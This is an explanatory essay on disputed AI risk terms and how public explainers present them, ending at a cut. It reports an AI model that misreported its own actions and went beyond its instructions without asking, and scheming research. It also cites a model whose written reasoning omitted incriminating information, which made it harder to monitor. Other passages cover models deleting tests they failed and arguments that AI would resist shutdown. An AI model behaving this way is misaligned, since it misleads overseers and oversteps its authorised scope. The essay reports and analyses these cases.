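# Explaining disputed AI risk terms to the public

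## What makes an AI risk term disputed, and how an explainer can be judged

Explainers of AI risk are texts, videos, books and reports that teach people without technical training how AI might do serious harm. They use a small specialist vocabulary, and informed people disagree about what several of the terms mean or whether they apply to any real system. Four of these terms are especially common: misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want from it), agency (the capacity to pursue goals through action), takeoff (the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). A writer can tell readers that a term is disputed or simply pick one meaning. The choice affects how much readers understand, and may also affect how much they trust the writer and how worried they are afterwards.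 The same choice can increase one of these and reduce another.

### The explainers of September 2026

News organisations published many AI risk explainers in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the alarm largely to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. By 9 September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) was addressing questions about "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of doom. More guides followed, including NPR's *A plain-English guide to AI jargon* (2026) and CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, both published on 19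 October.

*AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), a glossary of nine terms from the news site Zeteo, opens by warning that many of the terms lack an agreed meaning and refer to things that some experts think impossible. The abbreviations in its title stand for artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. In *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, published in Singapore's Straits Times, Jaipragas (2026) complained of a "torrent of specialist jargon". Jaipragas also pointed to a separate difficulty, the growing list of feared outcomes, which runs from mass unemployment through home-made bioweapons to human extinction. A reader may therefore know that p(doom) means "probability of doom" without knowing which of these outcomes a speaker means.

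Insiders have trouble with the vocabulary too. In August, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published *An Opinionated Glossary of AI* (Etzioni, 2026), which covers about 30 terms. GeekWire introduced it by remarking that everyone in tech uses such words but far fewer people could define them precisely.

### Three kinds of dispute

Zeteo's warning combines two separate disagreements, one about what a word means and one about whether the thing it names exists or ever will. Critics may also object to a word because they think it wrongly implies that a machine has a mind.

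Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an example of a term with several definitions in use at once. The research group AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it by breadth, as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range that a human can manage. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares three other well-known proposals and argues that they measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. Google DeepMind grades systems by how well and how widely they perform. A group of 33 authors compares a system's profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult. François Chollet disregards performance and measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

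Aguilera Briones then checked a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not be applied without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the individual results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The variation in results is the more durable finding, because it came from applying different definitions to the same systems.

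Human extinction is a different case because people who agree on what it means still disagree about whether AI will cause it. A clearer definition would not settle that dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, takes one of the most pessimistic views, arguing in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% allows a much greater chance of survival. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts the numbers and suggests that a person who cannot keep every part of the question in mind may "make up a number".

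Wording can still become vague again. Benthall (2026) takes the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the researcher Samuel Marks, and asks what outcomes could be *similarly* bad. In the Straits Times piece *Global tug of war over AI rules*, Chee, Koh and Lee (2026) use "existential threats" even more loosely, to cover mass disinformation as well as bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and advanced weaponry. Someone who reads that list of four and then hears a percentage for existential risk could easily apply it to the wrong event.

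"Hallucination" is the standard example of a word that suggests a mind. VandeHei (2026), in *AI 101*, tells readers that AI systems hallucinate, "which simply means they make stuff up". Nobody disputes that language models sometimes output citations to papers that do not exist, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, object to the name. They point out that a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience, whereas a language model perceives nothing and produces a sequence of words that is statistically likely given its training data. VandeHei's gloss is easier to follow than the jargon, but it also suggests a mind, because making stuff up is something people do.

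"Reasoning" is harder, because experts are unsure how much of a mind to attribute to AI systems. LaCroix and colleagues cite the paper in which Wei and colleagues introduced "chain-of-thought" prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning", but Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is actually reasoning. VandeHei, by contrast, gives a clear answer on a question that philosophers and AI researchers have not settled. When an imaginary reader asks whether AI systems think like humans, VandeHei replies "NO" and explains that their training teaches them to imitate how people write.

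These kinds of dispute need different treatment. A writer can settle a dispute over definitions, at least within an article, by stating which meaning the article uses. When people disagree about the future, readers need the evidence and some idea of who believes what. A writer who worries that a word implies the machine has a mind can instead describe what the machine did.

Explainers mislead people when they confuse one dispute with another, such as a disagreement over a word with a disagreement over a forecast. Zeteo's entry on AGI reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts his company will reach AGI by the end of 2026, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers AGI just a "marketing term". The entry also reports Amodei's admission that systems better than humans at most things are close, so the two may expect rather similar machines and disagree mainly about the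 label. Someone who reads the entry quickly could wrongly conclude that Amodei doesn't expect powerful AI soon.

### Contested or merely ambiguous

Some disputes over a word continue even after the speakers notice that they mean different things by it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that the proper use of certain concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, "inevitably involves endless disputes". Such a concept names a valued achievement with many parts. People rank the parts differently, changing circumstances alter what counts as the achievement, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

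Gallie illustrated a contested concept with a sport like skittles that has no points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and the supporters of each call their team "the champions". One could object that the teams are playing different games without noticing, so Gallie added a test to separate contested concepts from confused ones. All sides must trace their use of the concept to a shared model, or exemplar, whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop that model's achievement.

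"Intelligence" meets much of this description, and the same problem affects "AGI". Calling something intelligent is usually praise, and people weigh memory, learning and practical skill differently. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values, which more testing would not remove. Aguilera Briones finds a partial fit with Gallie's account and leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but it is far from clear that every camp accepts it as the standard.

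"AI safety" is perhaps a better fit. Nearly everyone favours it, but people disagree about which harms and whose interests come first. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a *concept*, a general idea that people can share, from a *conception*, one detailed version of it. "Alignment" works similarly, since it names a success and people disagree about what would count as succeeding. "Misalignment" names the corresponding failure.

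"Takeoff" and "p(doom)" look merely ambiguous by comparison, since neither names an achievement. If a speaker says what is speeding up and by what measure, or which disaster they mean and by what date, the only disagreement left is about the future. "Hallucination" is easier still, because "false output" can usually replace it. "Superintelligence" is a mixed case. The research term contains the contested word "intelligence", but the US administration's use of "superintelligence" for all AI only adds a second meaning.

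A glossary helps readers by giving takeoff a single firm definition, provided that the writer keeps to it. But a writer who defines AGI or alignment that way is taking a side, and readers ought to know that. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes the risk that a familiar shared term creates an illusion of agreement about goals that people dispute.

### Five things a text can change

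To call an explainer "effective" says little until one knows what effect its writer was after. Franzen's title tells readers that they should not worry, while Zeteo's staff offer theirs a cheat sheet. Researchers who test such texts can measure at least five outcomes:

- **Comprehension**: whether a reader can correctly restate the content, draw inferences from it or apply it to a new case.
- **Trust in the source**: whether the reader finds the author honest and competent. This is separate from trust in AI, which many surveys also ask about.
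- **Belief**: whether the reader accepts a claim as true, or how probable the reader thinks an event is.
- **Concern**: how worried the reader feels.
- **Policy support**: whether the reader favours a particular measure, such as compulsory safety tests.

A reader can fully understand an argument that AI could cause human extinction and reject it. Another can accept that the risk is real without worrying about it, or worry a good deal and still oppose a new law.

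An invented example shows how the outcomes can separate. Suppose that researchers set up a test to see whether an AI model would copy itself to a second computer, and that it did so in 6 runs out of 100. A short account says that an AI tried to escape from its laboratory. A full account explains the set-up, gives the figure and adds that experts disagree about what it means. A third group of people reads an article about museums. The results, all made up, might look like this:

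| Average result | Museum article | Short account | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (correct answers out of 5) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Trust in the author (0–10) | not asked | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Belief (estimated chance that AI escapes human control) | 30% | 42% | 36% |
| Concern (0–10) | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Support for compulsory safety tests | 70% | 73% | 73% |

Compared with the short account, the full one raises comprehension, lowers both trust and concern, and doesn't change policy support. A campaigner might prefer the short account and a teacher the full one, and the figures would support either choice.

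### How a survey experiment works

The museum study is a survey experiment, in which researchers give people different texts and then ask them all the same questions. It is an experiment because it uses *random assignment*, meaning that chance alone decides who reads what. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, education and existing worry about AI, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. If people had picked their own reading, the anxious might have chosen the escape story, and their high scores would mostly reflect their existing anxiety rather than the story's effect.

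The museum readers are the *control group*, and their scores show roughly where people stand without either account. They averaged 5.6, compared with 6.2 for readers of the full account and 6.8 for readers of the other, so both accounts probably raised concern and the full one raised it less. Without the control group, one might report that the full account "reduces concern". It also matters whether a control group read nothing, an unrelated article, or a neutral text about AI, because a neutral text about AI could itself shift opinions.

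*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and planned analysis on a dated record before they collect the data. By the usual standard, a text with no effect still has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference on any one outcome. With five independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real outcomes overlap, which changes the exact figure. A team that measures five outcomes and reports only the one that changed can make a chance result look like a real effect. A preregistered plan guards against this by letting readers see what the team set out to test.

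An *effect size* states how large a difference is. Sometimes the raw units are enough: the full account raised concern by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

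If the standard deviation for concern is 2.4 points, the full account has an effect of 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25 relative to the control group, and the short account has an effect of 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the short account would be more worried than a randomly chosen museum reader about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

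The size of an effect is separate from how certain it is. With 1,000 people in each group, the 0.6-point rise would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 0.9 points, and the text might have had no effect. In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant and can be mistaken for important ones. Readers in most such studies also answer the questions within minutes of reading, so an effect of any size may have faded a month later.

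## Misalignment: an everyday word with several technical meanings

Calling something misaligned compares it with something else. A mechanic who says that a car's wheels are misaligned means that they point the wrong way relative to the car. Writers on AI often call a system misaligned without saying what it fails to match, so readers have to guess. It might be what the developer intended, what the user wanted or what society values. Some writers use the word more strongly, to mean that the system pursues goals of its own.

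### Four meanings in use

Developers tend to measure a system against their own intentions. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a new version of its language model GPT-3, Fortune (2022) used "alignment problems" for the faults the company was trying to fix. GPT-3 tended to veer into descriptions of violence, and it often made things up. OpenAI addressed these faults partly by training the model further on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Misalignment in this sense covers almost any output the developer did not want, however mundane.

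In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) has AI models read real conversations and pick out "misaligned behaviors from how users respond". This method should catch an assistant that ignores a request, but it is less likely to catch one that pleases its user at somebody else's expense, because that user has no reason to complain.

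A third usage compares the system with human values in general. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, cites a definition under which a system's goals and behaviour should "align with human values throughout their operation". People disagree about values, so in this usage misalignment comes closest to being an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense.

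The strongest usage attributes hidden aims to the machine. The Decoder, a news site, reported on a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers list misalignment with the developer's intent as only one condition for scheming, alongside others such as strong goal-directedness. On their account a system can be misaligned without scheming, but a reader who knows AI mainly from films about robot uprisings may not separate the two. (Whether an AI system literally has goals is a further dispute.)

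The same behaviour can count as aligned under one of these meanings and misaligned under another. Suppose a bank trains a chat assistant to recommend its most expensive loan. When a customer asks for the cheapest one, the assistant recommends the expensive one, which is what the bank intended but fails the customer. Another customer asks for help forging payslips, and the assistant helps, although the bank trained it to refuse. It has served that customer but failed the bank and, most people would say, society. Neither case requires the assistant to have goals of its own.

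### The word in three documents

In *The Problem*, MIRI defines the alignment of superintelligent AI as the technical problem of directing it "at intended objectives", which makes the developer's intentions the standard. But the failure MIRI fears is a system with its own aims, which MIRI expects "to pursue the wrong goals".

MIRI divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is the task of picking the right goal, and failures resemble stories in which a careless wish comes true. *Inner alignment* is the task of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because training adjusts a system's visible behaviour and gives engineers no way to check what the system is aiming at. It draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people acquired, among other things,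 a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. An AI system might likewise acquire a stand-in for the goal its developers intended, behave well in training and go badly wrong when it becomes more capable. MIRI adds that such a system would treat any attempt to correct it or switch it off as an obstacle.

Laboratories also use "misalignment" for more ordinary events. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September 2026) uses the word for "unexpected or concerning model behavior" and includes six reports of such behaviour. Behaviour is "unexpected" if it differs from what the developer predicted, but "concerning" doesn't specify who is concerned, or about what. The next day's wire story, ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), used both "concerning" and "misalignment"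 in its headline, and a reader could easily take misalignment to mean any AI behaviour that worries people.

Later that month, Zeff (2026) defined alignment in a Wall Street Journal news report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, as how well a model adheres to "what humans would like it to do". This definition is clear and short, and it isn't wrong. But "humans" could mean OpenAI's staff, its customers or everyone, and they may want different things, as the bank's two customers show.

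### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff was reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It showed more "deception", meaning that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

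Someone who heard only that the model had failed its alignment tests would draw a different conclusion under each meaning of the word.

| Meaning of "misaligned" | What a reader would conclude | How well Jain's account supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to do what OpenAI intended | Training went partly wrong, and testing caught the fault | Well |
| It failed its users | It oversteps its instructions and misreports its work | Well |
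| It conflicts with society's values | It has bad morals or gives harmful advice | Poorly: most people value honesty, but the faults concerned how it carried out tasks |
| It pursues goals of its own | It was plotting, and OpenAI stopped it in time | Not established either way |

People would be most alarmed by the conclusion that the model was plotting, and some coverage made that conclusion easy to reach. Moon (2026) used the word "deceptive" in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In ordinary English, to deceive someone is to mislead them on purpose. A model might report a check it never ran because reports of checks usually follow similar tasks in its training data, or because training rewarded accounts that sounded complete. It might also do so to conceal an aim. Counting false reports does not establish which explanation is correct.

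Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the episode as a product fault with no bearing on larger dangers. Experts disagree about how much it reveals about those dangers. In comments on MIRI's *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that an existing model was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. The commenter thought alignment methods were already failing and more failures were likely. Another replied that if methods against such cheating worked well while AI improved slowly, they would probably survive one more tenfold increase in effective computing power. Both accepted that models cheat on tests but disagreed about how far evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones, which no definition of misalignment will settle.

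A good one-sentence gloss therefore has to describe the behaviour and limit what readers infer from it. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) did the first without using the word "misalignment", reporting that the model could "act beyond a user's instructions" and fail to give an accurate account of its actions. A fuller version might read: "OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions truthfully and at asking before it went beyond its instructions, which neither proves nor rules out a hidden goal." Without the comparison, readers might think the behaviour was new, and the last clause addresses whether the model was plotting. The sentence is rather long for a news story, so a writer short of space could drop the comparison first.

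### Glosslighting

LaCroix and colleagues argue that this kind of confusion is a predictable result of how the AI field chooses its words. They start from *polysemy*, where one word has several related meanings. Most polysemy is *innocent*. Speakers rely on context and rarely need a single precise sense to be understood. *Strategic* polysemy exploits a word's multiple senses. It can be harmless, as in puns, but it becomes pernicious when it regularly gives some listeners a false impression that the speaker can disown by falling back on another sense.

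Insinuation protects politicians in the same way. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush, who used to cite Dred Scott as a wrong US Supreme Court decision. Bush was hinting at a willingness to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but anyone who objected would have found no such statement on the record.

They call the AI version *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight". They define it as using "technically redefined or polysemous terms to evoke familiar meanings" while remaining able to deny those meanings by pointing to a specialised definition.

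People can glosslight without intending to deceive. A researcher may sincerely mean only the technical sense, but journalists, investors and voters will still hear the familiar one. Institutions also reward the vivid word, since it makes a paper look novel, a product stand out and a headline work. LaCroix and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Jennifer Saul's account of unintentional dogwhistles, in which people who say "inner city" without knowing its coded use still pass on its framing. On this view, a speaker's responsibility depends on what they could foresee. Those who borrow a familiar word when they could have coined a new one can predict how outsiders will take it, so carrying on regardless is "wilful disregard", even if they add scare quotes or a disclaimer in a footnote.

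LaCroix and colleagues waver on whether glosslighting requires intent. In their introduction, they count exploiting a word's flexibility as strategic even if it is "merely foreseeable", but their fuller definition requires a speaker who intends to convey distinct senses. They settle on the broader version, which could cover a lot of innocent jargon. Physicists gave "work" and "force" narrow meanings long ago, and students predictably misunderstand them. One could reply that physicists gain nothing from the misunderstanding, but then gain is what separates glosslighting from ordinary technical vocabulary, and a critic should show who gained in each case.

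LaCroix and colleagues use "alignment" as one of their main examples. They argue that in public debate the word evokes moral harmony between AI and human values. In practice, engineers pursue it through narrow substitutes, such as a score that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Developers can then suggest that a system is ethical while committing only to particular techniques or test results. They also note that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug. They see the newer word as part of a shift from debugging programs before release to managing large systems afterwards.

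OpenAI used the word in two ways in September 2026, and only one of them fits this description well. The title of *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on the company's community forum, describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". The evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which calls Astra "better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its "authorized scope". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

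Halving those flags is a real improvement, but a customer who takes "aligned" to mean "shares my values" has received a much larger assurance than the figures support. The company benefits from that reading and can cite the test results if challenged, though it did publish those results. The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor because it was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) promises to explain where each method of measurement "falls short".

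With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI used alignment terms to explain why it was giving up a product launch. The company had no obvious benefit from any ambiguity in the word "alignment", but readers could misunderstand it just as badly as when a company does benefit. A writer can therefore object that the word is unclear without accusing anyone of glosslighting.

Some researchers have run experiments on humanlike wording, but the case against "alignment" rests on philosophical argument. LaCroix and colleagues support theirs with examples from research papers, company announcements and headlines, but they did not measure any effect on readers. Their claim that lay readers are "virtually guaranteed" to take words like "alignment" in a humanlike sense is a prediction that an experiment could test. Their closest empirical evidence is a study by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less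 about AI are more receptive to it. That correlation doesn't isolate the effect of any word. A direct test would randomly assign people to read either that a model was "misaligned" or that it misreported its actions, and then ask both groups whether it meant to do harm.

### What the substitutes lose

An appendix to the paper lists 21 "hype-laden" terms with literal descriptions. LaCroix and colleagues intend it as an aid for researchers who talk to journalists and policymakers, and they accept that specialists may still need the shorthand. Five entries bear on misalignment:

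| Term | Literal description |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely outputs match developer or user preferences; more simply, "a software bug or design defect" |
| Friendliness | "Alignment constraints or guardrails" |
| Honesty | "Reliability under specific benchmarks" |
| Scheming | "Goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives" |
| Hallucination | "Output divergence from training distribution" |

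Literal descriptions are hard to write. Misalignment is presumably a bug, since alignment is the absence of one. The entry for alignment mentions developers and users but not society. The substitute for "friendliness" contains the word "alignment". The entry for hallucination is also hard to reconcile with the body of the paper, where LaCroix and colleagues describe an invented citation as a *likely* product of the training data.

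"Bug" has advantages for a general reader. It doesn't suggest a mind, and people already hold the company that made a product responsible for fixing its bugs. A headline reading "OpenAI cancels model over defects" would have been accurate without frightening anyone unnecessarily.

Still, "bug" loses some of what "misalignment" conveys. A programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them, but nobody wrote a line that made GPT-6.1 Astra misreport its actions. MIRI describes modern AI as "grown" because engineers write a learning procedure that produces a network they don't fully understand. "Design defect" is more accurate. Khlaaf notes that software failures in general are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that only a design change or something similar can remove.

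A bug also normally makes a program worse at its job, but Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. MIRI's whole argument concerns a highly competent system with the wrong goal, while someone who reads "bug" will picture something that crashes. The bank's loan assistant had no bug. It did exactly what the bank specified, and the customer still ended up with the expensive loan.

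The word "constraint" fits half of the GPT-6.1 Astra case. A model that goes ahead without permission has crossed a limit, but falsely reporting that work is finished does not obviously cross one. "Constraint" also names a remedy rather than the fault.

LaCroix and colleagues also recall an older proposal that may be more useful to writers than the table. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use a meaningless label such as G0034 and then see whether they could convince anyone that the program understood something. Writers can test an explainer the same way. A reader learns nothing from "GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests of G0034", so the writer has to add what the model did. MIRI's central claim can be stated without the term, as "engineers cannot reliably make an AI pursue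 the goal that they choose". After giving the description, the writer can put "misalignment" back as a label for it. Experiments on jargon could test whether readers benefit from having the label as well.

### Alignment is not the same as safety

After OpenAI's model failed alignment tests, headlines reported a safety problem. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to "safety concerns" in its opening sentence, as Zeff does. Some safety engineers object to treating alignment and safety as equivalent. Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that alignment belongs with what engineers call *system requirements*, statements of what a system must do to meet the needs of the people it is for. *Safety* means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

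Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car gets into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to speed up, slow down or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared (about a fifth of gravitational acceleration). A car that cuts sharply in front of a motorcyclist to reach its lane meets the first requirement but breaks the second. Khlaaf argues that treating the two as one has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

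OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. The company planned for harm from "misuse or misalignment", where misuse means that a person directs the model to do damage. A model that carries out a criminal's instructions is aligned with its user but still dangerous to other people.

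Failing an alignment test doesn't by itself show how dangerous a model is. Khlaaf distinguishes a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, from a *risk*, which also includes how severe and likely the harm is. A model that accesses outside tools without permission may do little damage on an isolated test computer but a great deal on a hospital's network. Engineers in other fields therefore specify the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate. General-purpose models have no such specification, and Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess their safety without one.

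A defender of the broad definition could reply that human values include not hurting bystanders, so a fully aligned system would also be safe. Khlaaf anticipates this objection and answers that well-meant specifications still produce hazards, as they do in every other safety-critical industry. The defender's argument is perhaps strongest for the superintelligent systems that worry MIRI, where misalignment would itself be the main hazard. But even there, the fact that a misaligned system would be unsafe doesn't mean an aligned one would be safe, particularly if "aligned" means obedient to whoever controls it.

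Since Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, laboratories have adopted some of the engineers' methods. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, already used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines include the investigation of misalignment incidents, along with technical safeguards and operating rules, as part of a larger argument for safety. Khlaaf might welcome the method but still object to including misalignment, having argued that alignment should not count even as a subset of safety.

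## Agency: saying that an AI "wants" something

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals through action, and people use the word for anything from a program that selects its next step to a being with intentions. Much of the dispute concerns the verb "want". A person who wants something usually feels a desire and acts on it. An AI system might act the same way without feeling anything, and researchers have no agreed test for feelings in a machine. Someone who writes that an AI "wants" to avoid shutdown may mean only that it acts to avoid shutdown, but readers can easily think the writer means that it also feels a desire to.

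### Wanting defined by behaviour

The verb "want" is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online resources, defines the word by behaviour. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. It may or may not have humanlike desires or feelings. *Learning to Want* also predicts that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things.

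Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose someone asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that is full. A system that reports the problem and stops shows little wanting. One that joins the waiting list, watches for cancellations and calls back under another name shows a good deal, whether or not it feels anything. An observer can test for this kind of wanting by blocking one route to a result and seeing whether the system finds another.

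Soares used the word this way before the book, and called it wanting "in the behaviorist sense", after the psychologists who studied what animals do and set aside what they feel. He connected wanting with long projects, which nobody can plan completely because something always goes wrong. A system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target after each setback. AI systems at the time were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares regarded these as more or less the same fact. He added that a system could end up wanting something other than the target its developers trained it to reach.

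Critics replied that answering questions about a goal is different from having it. A system might be excellent at saying which action would best achieve one user's goal, and just as good when the next user wants the opposite. It would adapt to obstacles if someone described them and asked again. But the user could change what it "wants" by typing something else, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on goals that people cannot control or test for. One critic accused Soares's side of switching definitions partway through the argument. If completing any long task counts as wanting, it doesn't follow that a system that wants something will undermine its safety tests.

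Another critic gave the example of a chess program, which finds a way to win against almost anything its opponent plays but does nothing to stop someone overturning the board. Soares counts chess skill as a limited form of wanting, directed at positions on the board. Whether "the program wants to win" is true therefore depends on which obstacles the writer means, and a writer who doesn't name them leaves out the most important information.

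Some defenders of Soares answered that people should look at the whole system, not just the model. A model that will answer any question doesn't "want" anything in particular. But a larger program can repeatedly ask it for the next step toward one goal and carry out each step, and the combination may pursue that goal persistently.

### Agents as program loops

Companies sell many combinations of a language model and other software as "agents". In *Clanker* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher lists what an agent contains: a language model, a prompt, some tools, a bit of context and "a boring tool loop". The program that runs the loop sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command for editing files. The model outputs text that requests one of the tools. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's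 output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

Ronacher dislikes the word "agent" because in everyday use an agent decides, negotiates and can take the blame. He thinks agency belongs to the people and organisations that deploy the machine. If his coding tool submits a change to somebody's software, he considers it his own proposal, and if a tool deletes a company's database, he holds the tool's user responsible. He prefers "clanker", a mocking word for a robot, though he worries that other people use it in racist jokes.

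This is a strong argument about responsibility, since a company should not be able to excuse itself by saying that the agent decided. It has much less bearing on behaviour. Nobody can predict how persistently a system will pursue a task just from knowing that it is a loop, and Ronacher himself reports that these loops sometimes edit code for a very long time with surprising results, which is close to what Soares means by wanting. One can consistently believe that a system wants things in the behavioural sense and that its owner is to blame for whatever it does.

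### Drexler's objection

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the technology researcher Eric Drexler (2025) rejects the verb "want" altogether. He argues that people expect AI to want things because animals were the only intelligent beings they had known. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to preserve itself stops passing on its genes, so every mental capacity in animals developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers instead keep the network settings, designs and training methods that perform best on tasks, and a system's own survival is not part of the score. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred for usefulness at the expense of their fitness in the wild.

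Drexler argues that, by default, this process produces *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He uses this idea to counter a well-known argument that an advanced AI would resist shutdown because almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI still exists. He says this is true only of systems that act on final goals of their own, rather than just reasoning about goals, and that many writers leave out this condition.

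The essay makes a more qualified claim than its title. In a note, Drexler accepts that AI systems can show goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour. This might come from training by reward, designs that keep a goal in place or economic pressure. It might also come from imitation, because language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and can reproduce those patterns in contexts that prompt them. He calls this *contingent agency* and considers it easier to prevent than an inborn drive because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change.

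Part of Drexler's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what "want" means. Under their definition, a model that persistently imitates a person trying to stay alive wants to survive, wherever the pattern came from. Drexler uses the word only for a drive that organises a whole system the way survival organises an animal.

The remaining disagreement is about the future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable systems to want things. Drexler thinks that responsive agency can work at every level of capability, even for civilisation-scale projects, if people divide planning, execution and checking among separate systems and keep the decisions for themselves. Surveys of AI experts have found a similar split between "tool" and "agent" views. Drexler's argument from selection is stronger against an inborn survival instinct than against persistent goals in general, because customers who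 want long tasks finished give developers a reason to train for persistence. MIRI's comparison with the human taste for sugar requires only some unintended goal, which need not be survival.

Drexler doesn't think AI is safe either. He worries mainly about systems that become so good at pleasing people that they damage human judgement and values, and he cites social media feeds as an early case. Quoting only his title would mislead readers about his views.

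### The TaskRabbit story and its retellings

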